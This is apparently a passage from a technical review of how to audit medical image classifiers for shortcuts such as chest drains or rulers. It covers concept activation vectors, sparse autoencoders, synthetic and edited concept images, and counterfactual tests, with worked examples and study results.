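Pseudo-labels are especially risky when the labelling model makes the same mistake as the model under audit. Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) provide a likely example in *RadPRISM*. They used a language model to split the reports of 203,602 chest X-ray examinations into passages about 19 concepts, then trained a vision-language model to match the passages to the images. Judged against labels from the reports, the vision-language model detected pacemakers with an AUC of 0.992 and chest drains with an AUC of 0.955. A labelling model this good could help an auditor find rare combinations, such as a drain without a pneumothorax.

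For pneumothorax itself, the AUC on images from another hospital was 0.973, but the spot the model highlighted most lay inside the radiologists' outline in only 10% of cases (95% confidence interval 0% to 30%). Drexel and colleagues suspect that the images were too coarse to show the lung's edge clearly and that the model recognised the condition from chest tubes and other context.

If an auditor used such a model to label "visible lung edge", many of the labelled images might simply be images with drains. The CAV would then point towards drains, so a pneumothorax detector that relied on drains would seem to use the lung's edge, and the auditor would wrongly approve it.

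Models can learn systematic omissions from expert labels too. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) compared SkinCon's labels for light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that an image had the label "erythema" were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the annotators probably missed some of it, although a check against separately written captions could not confirm this. A concept model trained on the labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25.

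Li and colleagues also tried three automatic methods for finding labelling errors. The methods had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65 for detecting redness that the captions mentioned but the SkinCon labels omitted, compared with 0.72 for guessing from the disease alone. All three methods relied on the concept model, which may have learned to reproduce the omissions.

These findings limit what MONET's own test results show. Measured against SkinCon's labels, MONET was about equally accurate for all skin tones. But if MONET and the annotators both overlooked faint redness on dark skin, the test would count that as agreement.

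An auditor can look for shared blind spots by asking an expert to label a small sample of images in which concepts that usually occur together appear separately. For "visible lung edge", the sample should include pneumothoraces without a drain and drains without a pneumothorax.

### Finding patterns before naming them

Auditors can also start without phrases by looking for groups of images that a model handles similarly. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes a saliency map for each image of a class and groups similar maps. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues applied it to a melanoma classifier in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) and found a group of images with the black circle that a microscope lens leaves around the lesion.

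Images with rulers did not form a group when the researchers compared how much each pixel contributed, because a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture. They did form one when the researchers instead compared how much each channel of an inner layer contributed.

An unusual group may reflect valid reasoning that the model seldom needs rather than a shortcut. A shortcut that affects most predictions may also not look unusual. For example, timestamps that the researchers planted in endoscopy images did not clearly stand out as outliers. For such cases, the researchers suggest sorting all of a class's predictions into typical strategies and inspecting each strategy.

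Matrix factorisation splits activations into directions without labels. It approximates a table of activations *A*, with one row per image, by a product *UV*. Each row of *V* is a candidate concept direction, and *U* contains the amount of each direction in each image. Someone then has to look at images to work out what the directions represent, and none of them is guaranteed to match the shortcut.

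### Growing a concept set from a few examples

Pahde and colleagues built these techniques into Reveal2Revise, a cycle in which developers find a shortcut, represent it as a direction, retrain or edit the model to rely on it less, and test the model again. They tried it on four medical datasets, one of which contains ECG recordings instead of images.

| Dataset | Task | Planted cue | Real cues |
|---|---|---|---|
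| ISIC 2019 | Melanoma in dermoscopy images | Black microscope circle | Plasters, rulers, skin markings |
| HyperKvasir | Abnormalities in endoscopy images | Timestamp | Insertion tubes |
| CheXpert | Enlarged heart on chest X-rays | Extra brightness | Pacemakers |
| PTB-XL | Heart disease in ECG recordings | Static noise | None studied |

The second step is the most useful for an auditor with few labels. The researchers fit a CAV, *h*, to a small group of suspicious images and rank all other images by *h*·*a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the image's activation. A person checks the top-ranked images, corrects their labels and fits the CAV again. The ranking revealed rulers and pacemakers in images originally labelled as having none.

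The ranking can only find cues that the chosen layer encodes. For example, CAVs from late layers could detect pacemakers, but those from early layers could not. The researchers found every cue they studied, but no single detection method was best for all of them. The brightness added to X-rays, for instance, was easy to spot by grouping images but hard by grouping neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

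The sparse autoencoder, also used in the RAD-DINO experiment described earlier, has an encoder that turns the activation *a* into the long, mostly inactive list of features *z*, and a decoder that uses *z* to produce a rebuilt activation *â*. Training minimises the reconstruction error |*a* − *â*|². Ideally, each entry in *z* then represents a single concept.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, automatically generated concept labels for features of two foundation models, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. For each of 100 features per model, MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, wrote a description based on five images that strongly activated the feature and on details such as the scan type and anatomy. In a separate run, MedGemma was then given the same images and had to choose among five descriptions.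 It chose correctly for 83 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose model, and 70 of BiomedParse, a medical one. Guessing would have given about 20 for each model.

Naming a shortcut would be harder. The 100 features were the most coherent of several thousand, and many of the wrong descriptions may have been easy to rule out because they were picked at random. MedGemma both wrote and judged the descriptions, so a systematic misreading could go unnoticed. The scans excluded pathological cases, and Wesp and colleagues describe expert evaluation as a key next step. A low reconstruction error cannot replace that evaluation, because autoencoders reproduced up to 91.5% of the variance in the activations of an untrained network, which had learned nothing about anatomy.

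*MedSAE* (2025) used MedGemma to name features of MedCLIP, the chest X-ray model whose probes the previous section discussed. One of the best-scoring names combined severe fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin, so either the feature or its name covered several findings. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) found features in a mammography model that tended to match the outlined masses and calcifications, as well as several confounding factors.

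A vision-language model can also name a network's individual neurons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports using a CLIP model trained on skin lesions to do this for a melanoma classifier, and finding neurons for scale bars, blue plasters and red skin. The researchers then measured how much each neuron contributed to the output, which is better evidence of a shortcut than a name alone. Plasters and red skin contributed strongly to the "other" class, while scale bars contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

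In the RAD-DINO experiment, a language model flagged features as spurious, and the researchers then trained a pneumothorax classifier with a penalty for relying on them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports that accuracy in the worst-performing group reached its ceiling. The flagged features therefore probably captured most of the drain shortcut, although some could still have been medically valid.

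### How much inspection is left?

The number of images a person must check depends mainly on how many candidates a method produces. In the chest X-ray test of VCR, Janizek and colleagues displayed 14 images for each of the top 20 words in each direction, or 560 in all. One person could check those in an afternoon. The most detailed level of the BiomedParse autoencoder alone had 2,610 coherent features, and viewing five images for each would mean checking about 13,000 images. Narrowing the list to 120 features, as in the RAD-DINO experiment, would reduce that to 600.

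| Method | What a person still has to do | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels from MONET | Check a sample of images for each concept and patient group | Mistakes shared with the reference labels |
| VCR | View the top images for each leading word, then edit images to test the cue | Cues that depend on position |
| SpRAy | Judge whether each unusual group reflects a shortcut | Shortcuts too common to look unusual |
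| Matrix factorisation | Work out what each direction represents | Shortcuts without a direction of their own |
| Reveal2Revise | Judge the first group, then check the top-ranked images in each round | Cues that the chosen layer doesn't encode |
| Sparse autoencoder with automatic names | Compare the names with the images | Features with a plausible but wrong name |

Much of this work doesn't require a specialist. Anyone can see that the top images for "purpura" show ink, but deciding whether a melanoma model should respond to red skin takes a dermatologist. Experts can therefore review a short list of doubtful cases instead of providing thousands of routine labels. None of these methods helps if the collection contains no images of the concept. The auditor then has to find some elsewhere or generate them.

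## Can generated images replace real examples of a concept?

On present evidence, generated images cannot reliably replace real examples of a concept. A CAV from a synthetic concept set, made of generated or edited images, usually aligns only partly with one from real photographs. These comparisons used everyday concepts such as stripes and steeples. There appears to be no published medical equivalent, so an auditor who generates X-rays with chest drains needs to check them against real ones.

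Generated images could still supply combinations that are rare in hospital archives, such as a drain in a patient without a pneumothorax.

### Ways to make the images

The easiest way to generate examples of a concept is to prompt a text-to-image model. Many of these models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the text. The auditor needs no labelled images, but the generator must have learned what the phrase in the prompt means. A general-purpose model has probably been trained on far more images of zebras than of pigment networks.

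Another option is to fine-tune the generator on a few real examples, which someone has to find and label. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Objects* that the generator may overfit to those examples and produce less varied images. It can also learn accidental associations, according to Princeton University's *Introducing BeyondOBjects, a New Method to Improve Image Classification Models*. If all five X-rays used for fine-tuning showed ECG wires as well as a drain, the generator might add wires to every image of a drain.

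An auditor can also start from real images and change only part of them. To paste in a finding, the auditor needs at least a few source images in which it is outlined, plus images without the finding to use as backgrounds. Editing models that follow written instructions don't need outlines from the auditor, but their developers need many images with matching reports to train them.

### The test on 41 everyday concepts

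Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested the prompting approach without fine-tuning in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*. They used 50 to 120 real images for each of 41 concepts, which included textures, materials and objects. Three generators (Flux 1.1, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5) each produced 200 images per concept from fixed prompts. The team then computed CAVs in the last two convolutional layers of four networks trained on everyday photographs.

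They tested whether real and synthetic CAVs point the same way, and how closely CAVs from different subsets of the same images agree. They also tested whether real and synthetic CAVs give a concept the same importance, and whether that importance falls by the same amount when the concept disappears from the test images. For these last two tests, they mainly used Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that measures the size of a concept's influence as well as its direction.

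| Average result | Real images | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the real CAV | – | 0.541 | 0.539 | 0.588 |
| Similarity among images of one concept, measured with CLIP | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.911 | 0.876 |
| Difference from the real importance score | – | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Fall in importance after removing the concept | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

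A cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59 means that the real and synthetic CAVs were typically 54° to 57° apart. Similarity varied a lot between concepts. It was 0.87 for "honeycombed" images from Stable Diffusion but only 0.16 for "cast iron" images from Flux. No generator was best for every concept. For "chequered", Flux scored 0.22 and Stable Diffusion 0.66.

The synthetic images were also more alike than the real ones. When the researchers split a concept's images into two subsets and computed a CAV from each, the two CAVs agreed more closely for synthetic images than for real ones at every subset size. Astolfi and colleagues read this as a sign that the generators miss much of a concept's real variety.

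The differences in importance, about 0.04, are large relative to the scores from real images, which average about 0.07 across 30 of the concepts. For the spots of a Dalmatian, real images gave an importance of 0.171 and generated ones between 0.018 and 0.032. Generated images gave lower scores than real ones in most cases. For an auditor looking for shortcuts, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make the model seem to rely on a cue less than it does.

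Ordinary TCAV scores could also differ enough to change the conclusion. For leopard print and the class "leopard", the score was 0.98 with real images, 0.97 with images from GPT-Image-1, and 0.50 with images from Flux. A score of 0.50 means the concept had no consistent effect.

For the last question, GPT-Image-1 edited the test photographs to remove each concept, such as the grass in a picture of a golf ball. Importance fell about half as much with synthetic CAVs as with real ones. Much of that gap probably comes from the synthetic CAVs' lower starting scores. Judging by the same 30 concepts, removal cut importance by roughly 40% with real images and by 35% to 40% with synthetic ones. The synthetic CAVs therefore seem to have underestimated each concept's importance but shown a similar percentage drop when it was removed.

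### Why a stable CAV can be wrong

Agreement between two halves of a synthetic set is poor evidence that the CAV is right. If *V* is the spread of the generated images' activations, *M* is their number and *b* is the distance between the average the generator produces and the average of real images with the concept, the expected squared error of the estimated average is roughly

*b*² + *V*/*M*

Comparing two halves of the set measures only the second term. A uniform set has a small *V*, so its CAVs agree closely even with few images. Generating more images shrinks the second term further but does not change the error *b*.

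In the earlier two-number TCAV example, images with the concept had an average activation of (3, 1) and random images had (1, 1), so the correct CAV was (1, 0). Suppose generated concept images also have a trace left by the generator, such as unusually smooth texture, that raises the second number by 2. Their average activation would then be (3, 3). Comparing them with real random images would give a CAV of (0.71, 0.71), which is 45° from the correct one. All four pneumothorax images would have positive derivatives along this CAV, so the TCAV score would rise from 0.75 to 1.

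Generating the random images too would correct this kind of error. They would average (1, 3), and the trace would cancel out. Astolfi and colleagues used the same negative images for the real and synthetic CAVs and do not say where those images came from. If they were ordinary photographs, some of the mismatch may come from the generators' traces rather than from poorly rendered concepts. Sharing the negatives could also have reduced the mismatch, because any peculiarity in them would tilt both CAVs the same way.

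Matched negatives do not help if the generator produces too narrow a range of examples of the concept. A generator that produces only thick, sharply visible drains would yield a CAV for thick drains, and an audit could miss a classifier's response to thin ones.

Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, provide evidence that a network responds differently to generated images than to real ones. They paired 793 real photographs of scenes with generated versions containing the same listed objects, then compared activations in the final hidden layer of a scene classifier. When the generator worked from text alone, neurons associated with an object in the picture responded more strongly to the real image in 66% of comparisons. When it started from the real photograph, the figure was 74%, so staying close to the original didn't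 remove the difference.

The figures of 92% to 96% also reported for neurons that had fired strongly for the real image are less convincing, because a neuron picked for its unusually strong response to one image will tend to respond less to almost any other.

### Fine-tuning on real examples

*Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* (Campi, De Santis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same university, tested fine-tuning as well as prompting. It used a separate image-and-text model to discard generated images with errors or artefacts. The abstract reports faithful CAVs, particularly for simple concepts such as textures, and calls the fine-tuning results promising.

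Across the 34 concepts that Campi and colleagues list, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the average similarity between real and synthetic CAVs from 0.69 to 0.78, but the effect varied by concept. The gains were largest for some concepts that the original model had drawn badly. "Pen" rose from 0.32 to 0.93 and "striped" from 0.48 to 0.92. But "sphere" rose only from 0.40 to 0.48, and "steeple" fell from 0.85 to 0.75.

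These averages are higher than those of Astolfi and colleagues, even though the generators were older. A newer generator therefore doesn't guarantee a closer match, but the two studies differ in their concepts and methods, so this doesn't show that older generators are better.

The taxi sign example shows that uniformity among real images is a poor guide to how well synthetic images will represent a concept. The real photographs were very alike, which should make the concept easy to represent, but the synthetic CAVs reached a similarity of only 0.46 to 0.67.

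### Pasting lesions into healthy retinas

Medical researchers have used synthetic concept images, but they haven't compared concept activation vectors (CAVs) built from them with CAVs built from real images. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* comes closest, but it built its CAVs from real images and used generated ones only to vary a concept and watch the classifier's output. When the researchers used the generator to increase irregular pigmentation, a separate model measured a larger increase in blue-whitish veil, another sign of melanoma, than in pigmentation. A CAV for pigmentation built from such images would partly represent veil.

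Pasting gives more control. Corbetta and colleagues used it for diabetic retinopathy, with a public collection of retinal photographs in which experts had outlined the lesions. Their procedure makes images in pairs:

1. Choose a photograph of a healthy retina as the background.
2. Cut the outlined lesions, such as microaneurysms, from another photograph and paste them onto the background. This is the positive image.
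3. Cut patches from the same positions in a different healthy retina and paste those onto the same background. This is the negative image.
4. Repeat the pasting with further source photographs to strengthen the concept.

Both images contain pasted patches, so any seams should largely cancel out, as the generator's trace would with matched negatives. They also share a background, which keeps out other lesions that often accompany the one of interest.

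The team made 128 pairs. When each image contained lesions from only one source photograph, a linear classifier could barely separate positives from negatives in the network's activations. It separated them much better with five sources per image, and better still with ten. But adding more lesions makes an image look less natural, and making more pairs would have meant reusing the same few sources more often.

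Corbetta and colleagues sensibly tested separation on images made from different source photographs. But those test images were also composites, so the result doesn't show that the CAV detects microaneurysms in an untouched photograph. The researchers also say that good separation is necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful CAV.

LCRReg uses the concept vectors to train models rather than to audit them. During training, it adds a penalty when an image's activation points away from the directions that represent the chosen concepts. The test used artificial markers that matched the diagnosis in every training image but were swapped between healthy and diseased eyes in the test images.

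| Network | Swapped markers, ordinary training | Swapped markers, LCRReg | No markers, ordinary training | No markers, LCRReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 14.8% | 31.5% | 75.3% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% | 65.7% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| Inception-V3 | 18.0% | 49.1% | 79.7% | 66.3% |

The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%. LCRReg reduced the damage from the markers in all four networks, but only DenseNet-121 did better than guessing, and none of the individual improvements was statistically significant. In a separate experiment without artificial markers, average accuracy on five outside datasets rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The pasted concepts evidently carried some useful information, but these gains are little evidence of whether an audit using them would produce the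 right score.

The approach may be harder to apply to chest X-rays. An X-ray superimposes everything the beam passes through, so a patch containing a drain also contains the ribs and lung around it. The public tube tracings in CLiP also don't cover chest drains, so someone would have to outline drains first.

### Editing findings into chest X-rays

*Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) avoids outlines by using an editing model. It aims to fill gaps in training data, where a collection may contain many images for each diagnosis but few or none for a particular combination of findings.

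CARPA uses phrase rules written with expert guidance to turn each X-ray's report into a list of findings that are present or absent. It then changes the list by swapping one sign of a disease for another, adding findings from a second disease or deleting findings. An editing model called RadEdit uses the new list as a prompt to alter the original scan. This method needs no new image labels, but it depends on reports, both for the lists and for training RadEdit. Cues that radiologists seldom mention, such as the marker in the corner of an image, would be difficult to edit this way.

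The researchers fine-tuned the final layer of seven classifiers on 10,000 of these images. The F1 score, which balances missed findings against false alarms, improved for all seven, by 0.002 to 0.102. The area under the precision-recall curve improved for six, although the researchers write that it improved for all seven. AUC fell slightly for six. Images from the team's earlier method, *CoRPA* (2025), which generates a whole new X-ray from an altered report, made every classifier worse on all three measures.

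The results are less reassuring on whether the edited images show the intended concepts, which an audit would require. The team used LLaVA-Rad, a model that writes radiology reports, to describe the images, then compared its findings with the intended ones. On average, 49% of the findings it reported were not intended, and it missed 29% of the intended findings. Some of these errors may come from LLaVA-Rad rather than the images, and the paper gives no comparable figures for unedited scans.

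Two radiologists also reviewed 100 of the images. One judged 94% to be real X-rays and the other 88%, but they fully agreed with the listed findings in only 61% and 59%. A realistic image can therefore be a bad example of its concept. An auditor could discard doubtful images, but that again requires someone who can recognise the finding.

### A check with 30 real examples

Suppose an auditor has 30 real X-rays with a chest drain, several hundred generated ones and plenty of real X-rays without a drain. The 30 must not have been used to fine-tune the generator or as a source of material pasted into the synthetic images, because comparing the two sets would then make the synthetic one look better than it is.

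**Compare the directions.** The auditor computes one CAV from the real examples and one from the synthetic set, using the difference of means at the same layer and separate batches of negatives. Even perfect generated images would not give a cosine similarity of 1, because 30 real examples make a noisy CAV. To estimate that noise, the auditor can split the 30 into halves many times and average the similarity, *r*, between the two halves' CAVs. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate the reliability of a test from its two halves, then gives the reliability of the full set:

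*R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*)

A perfect synthetic CAV would have a similarity of about √*R* to the real one. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate the error from 20, 100 and 500 images, *r* would be 0.43, *R* would be 0.60 and √*R* would be 0.77.

The synthetic CAV is closer to the concept's true direction than the real CAV only if the two CAVs' similarity exceeds *R*. In this example, a similarity of 0.54 would mean the auditor is better off using only the 30 real images. The calculation assumes that those images fairly represent the concept. If they all come from one ward, a low similarity could be due to the real images rather than the synthetic ones.

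Because *R* depends on the concept, the network and the real examples, no fixed pass mark for the similarity would suit every audit.

An auditor can test the synthetic CAV on real images by taking the dot product of each image's activation with the CAV and measuring how well the results separate images with a drain from images without one. With 30 positives and 300 negatives, an AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.90, which is precise enough to detect a useless CAV but not to rank two decent ones.

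Negative images whose reports explicitly rule out a concept are a harder and more informative test of a CAV than random images. *FastCAV* (2025) found that chest X-ray CAVs separated a concept from these negatives less accurately than from random ones. This may be because radiologists tend to rule out a finding when the patient gives them cause to look for it, so these images may resemble the positives in other ways.

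The auditor should also balance the cues that accompany drains between the positive and negative images. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* did this for endoscopy, using concept sets of 45 images. For the polyp concept, it included surgical instruments in 20 of the positive images and 20 of the negative ones. For drains, the same approach would include ECG wires and pneumothorax equally often in the positive and negative images.

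The auditor runs TCAV on the same test images with the real-image CAV and the generated-image CAV, then repeats the test with CAVs trained on resampled sets of the 30 real examples to see how much the score varies. The auditor should report the average derivative along with the score, especially in a late layer where the score can only be 0 or 1. In such a layer, two very different CAVs could both score 1, and two similar CAVs could score 0 and 1 if their derivatives have opposite signs.

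If the synthetic result lies well outside the range of results from the real examples, the auditor should report the real result, however imprecise, and treat the synthetic one as at most a reason to investigate further. If the synthetic result lies inside that range but the range is very wide, the comparison has little power to detect a problem, and the auditor should rely more on the first two checks.

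The auditor has to repeat all this for each model, because the same generated images could represent a concept tolerably in one network and hardly at all in another. For lichen images generated by Flux, the similarity between real and synthetic CAVs averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across the networks and layers that Astolfi and colleagues tested.

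## What can be learned by changing one concept in an image?

Auditors can also use edited images to test a model directly, without a CAV. For example, an auditor can add a chest drain to an X-ray and compare the model's scores for the original and the edited version, which is called a counterfactual image. This test does not need a large concept set, but it works only if the edit changes nothing else that affects the model's scores, and few editing methods can guarantee that.

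### The average causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept as the model's average output with the concept set to present, minus its average output with the concept set to absent:

CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *f*(*I*) is the output for image *I*, and E is the average over images. The "do" means someone sets the concept *C*, rather than selecting images that already have it.

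The table applies this to a drain in three X-rays, with invented logits from a pneumothorax model.

| Image | Pneumothorax | Logit without drain | Logit with drain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.0 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| B | No | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| C | No | −3.0 | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Average | | −1.33 | −0.33 | +1.0 |

The average effect is 1.0, which multiplies the predicted odds of pneumothorax by about 2.7. The predicted probability rises by 0.15 on average, and more than half of that comes from image B. If the model raised an alarm at 0.3, only image B's result would change. Its probability rises from 0.12 to 0.38, which would trigger a false alarm.

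Suppose only patient A had a drain in the original images. Comparing the unedited images would give a difference of 2.2 − (−2.5) = 4.7, mostly because A has a pneumothorax and the others do not. Editing avoids this error because it compares each patient's image with an altered version of the same image. Individual effects can still cancel out in the average. If the drain had lowered C's logit by 2.7, the average effect would be zero, so an auditor should report the individual differences too.

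Goyal and colleagues illustrated the point by training a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In their images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, and the causal effect of colour was zero. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, probably because colour and orientation were so strongly correlated.

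For images that are harder to recolour, Goyal and colleagues trained a generator that takes a concept label as input. It can produce both images of a pair from scratch, or encode an existing image and rebuild it with the label flipped. They tested both methods on scenes into which they had pasted an object, so they knew the true effect. When the object appeared in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, the true effect was 0.694. Pairs generated from scratch gave an estimate of 0.651, but rebuilding existing images gave only 0.345. Auditors would usually prefer to alter real patients' images, but in this test that method gave only about half the true effect.

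The generator also needed concept labels for its training images, so this approach does not solve the shortage of labels.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. Changing the diagnosis should have a large effect, and changing a random dummy concept should have almost none. Their generator for coloured digits passed both. Neither check would catch a generator that adds ECG wires whenever it adds a drain, because the dummy concept is unrelated to everything else.

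### Drawing or erasing an object

An auditor can paste a visible object into an image or paint over one that is already there. The COVID-19 study did this with left/right markers, and Nauta and colleagues did it with coloured patches. Both teams also altered other areas or used a neutral filling, to check that the editing itself did not cause the change in the model's output.

*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a test of how a melanoma classifier is affected by the dark corners that a microscope lens can leave in a skin image. The classifier had trained on images without them. On test images with large dark corners, its specificity was 0.01, meaning it misclassified almost every benign lesion as melanoma. Filling in the corners by extending the surrounding pixels raised specificity to 0.50.

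The corners clearly affected the output, but the classifier could not have learned them as a shortcut, because its training images had none. It more likely responded to dark areas in general, since melanomas are often dark. It is less clear why the classifier still labelled half of the benign lesions as melanoma. The filling may have left traces, or those lesions may have looked suspicious anyway.

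Changing one concept is assumed to leave the rest of the image the same. Drawing an object breaks that assumption if the object has unnaturally sharp edges or covers part of the anatomy. Erasing an object requires inventing what was behind it. Even a perfectly drawn object can create an unfamiliar combination, such as a drain in a patient with no other sign of treatment, and the model's output may change because of that combination rather than the drain itself.

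### Moving through a generator's latent space

An auditor can't paste in an enlarged heart so easily, because the surrounding lung has to change shape with it. One alternative uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers *z*, its latent code, and rebuilds the image from that code. Adding a concept direction *v* to the code before rebuilding gives an altered image:

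*x*′ = *D*(*z* + *αv*)

where *D* is the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the image and *α* sets the size of the change.

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, tried this on chest X-rays. They computed each CAV in the autoencoder's latent space from 250 images with a finding and 250 without it, using labels that software had extracted from reports. They measured how well the altered area overlapped with boxes marking the finding, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). They compared their method with Latent Shift, an earlier method that moves the code in whatever direction changes a classifier's output.

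| Finding | CAVs from ChestX-ray14, averaged | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Partial lung collapse | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The method worked reasonably well only for enlarged hearts. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder reproduces small details too poorly, and that small findings are harder because they can appear anywhere in the lung. Both problems would probably also affect chest drains and the thin line at the lung's edge. The CAVs were also unstable. For partial lung collapse, CAVs from different batches of the same dataset had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27, although averaging several CAVs gave much more consistent directions.

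The study measured where the images changed, but not how a diagnostic model responded to them. An auditor who measures that response should compare the altered image with an unaltered reconstruction, not with the original X-ray. The autoencoder may blur the lung's edge, and that alone could change the diagnostic model's output.

Moving an image along a concept's direction can also change features that usually occur with the concept. If many patients with enlarged hearts have pacemakers, moving along the enlarged-heart direction may add a pacemaker to the image.

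### Editing with a diffusion model

Diffusion editors add noise to an image and then remove it, using a text prompt to guide the removal. They can produce more convincing detail than a simple autoencoder, but a prompt does not limit the change to one place. *RadEdit* (2023), which presents the editor later used in CARPA, reports that an editing method with a prompt but no mask changed the position and shape of the lung border on chest X-rays. In an audit of a pneumothorax detector, that could alter the sign the model is supposed to use. *Context-Preserving Dermoscopic Editing* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues) describes a similar problem in skin images, where general-purpose editors often change the whole picture.

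RadEdit uses two masks, one for the area to edit and one for the area to keep. To remove a pneumothorax but leave the drain, an auditor would put the collapsed part of the lung in the first mask and the drain in the second. Someone has to draw these masks or check the ones that software draws.

An edit may also fail to add or remove the concept. In one experiment in *MaskMedPaint* (2024), a diffusion method added rulers to 39.3% of benign skin images and removed them from 46.9% of malignant ones, as measured by a ruler detector with 98.5% accuracy. If a ruler always raised a model's logit by 1, an auditor who assumed that every edit to a benign image had added a ruler would report an average effect of about 0.4.

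People can catch some failures by looking. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) used a diffusion model to erase skin lesions, and reviewers rejected 25 of 334 images because of visible faults. Other failures are harder to see. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, about four in five generated images in one test initially had an average colour outside the range of 99% of real images. Eye specialists could hardly tell the retinal counterfactuals in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* from real images, but an image can look entirely real and still differ from the original in several ways.

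Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, compared how different artefacts affect melanoma classifiers. They used diffusion edits to add one kind of artefact at a time to skin images from the ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2 datasets, then ran the classifiers on each image with and without the artefact. The classifiers were most sensitive to ink markings, rulers and patches.

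Ink and patches also affected melanoma classifiers in earlier experiments with real photographs and pasted objects, which makes the diffusion results more credible. The ranking of artefacts is less certain, because it also depends on how large and realistic the generator made each one. If a classifier responded strongly to a huge ruler and weakly to a few faint hairs, that would not show that rulers matter more in ordinary images.

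Jin and Ghassemi also trained classifiers on whole images, on the lesion alone and on the background alone. Those trained on whole images did best, so the background adds useful information, though some of it may be a shortcut. They also filtered the images and found that low-frequency features, meaning gradual changes in brightness and colour, were essential for predicting melanoma. A tool that adds separate objects can't test whether a model relies on features like these.

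### Letting dermatologists name the differences

All these edits start from a concept the auditor has already chosen. An auditor can also start from the model's output, by altering an image until the prediction changes and then asking experts what is different. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a network to alter medical images in this way. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, added a systematic reading of the altered images by dermatologists.

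*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes that study in full. The team audited five classifiers. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) were smartphone apps, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition. The images showed melanomas and benign lesions that resemble them. They included 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019 and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of images from online dermatology atlases.

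For each classifier and each image collection, the team trained a separate generator to turn one image into a "benign" version and a "malignant" version. Training minimised

*L* = *L*(realism) + 3*L*(recovery) + *L*(target)

The realism term penalises images that a second network can tell from real ones. The recovery term penalises changes that the generator can't reverse, and the target term penalises images for which the classifier doesn't give the desired prediction. The researchers lowered the recovery term's weight from 100 in the original method to 3 so that people could see the differences, so the amount of change in each pair was partly their choice.

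They also corrected a fault in the original method that would have misled an audit. The second network compared generated images only with real images that had received the same prediction, so if malignant lesions tended to have less hair around them, the generator might remove hair even though the classifier ignored it. They compared the generated images with all real images instead.

Two dermatologists first rejected pairs with visible faults. For each classifier, they then examined pairs made from 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs, without knowing which classifier was involved or which image was meant to look malignant. They said which image in each pair looked more like a melanoma and how the two differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team merged equivalent phrases, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", into a list for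 the remaining pairs, to which the dermatologists could add new terms.

The table shows the main features they noted. A "malignant" effect means the feature was more prominent in the version that the classifier called malignant.

| Feature | Classifiers | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | All five | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | All five | Usually malignant |
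| Irregular pigment network | DeepDerm, Scanoma, SSCD | Malignant |
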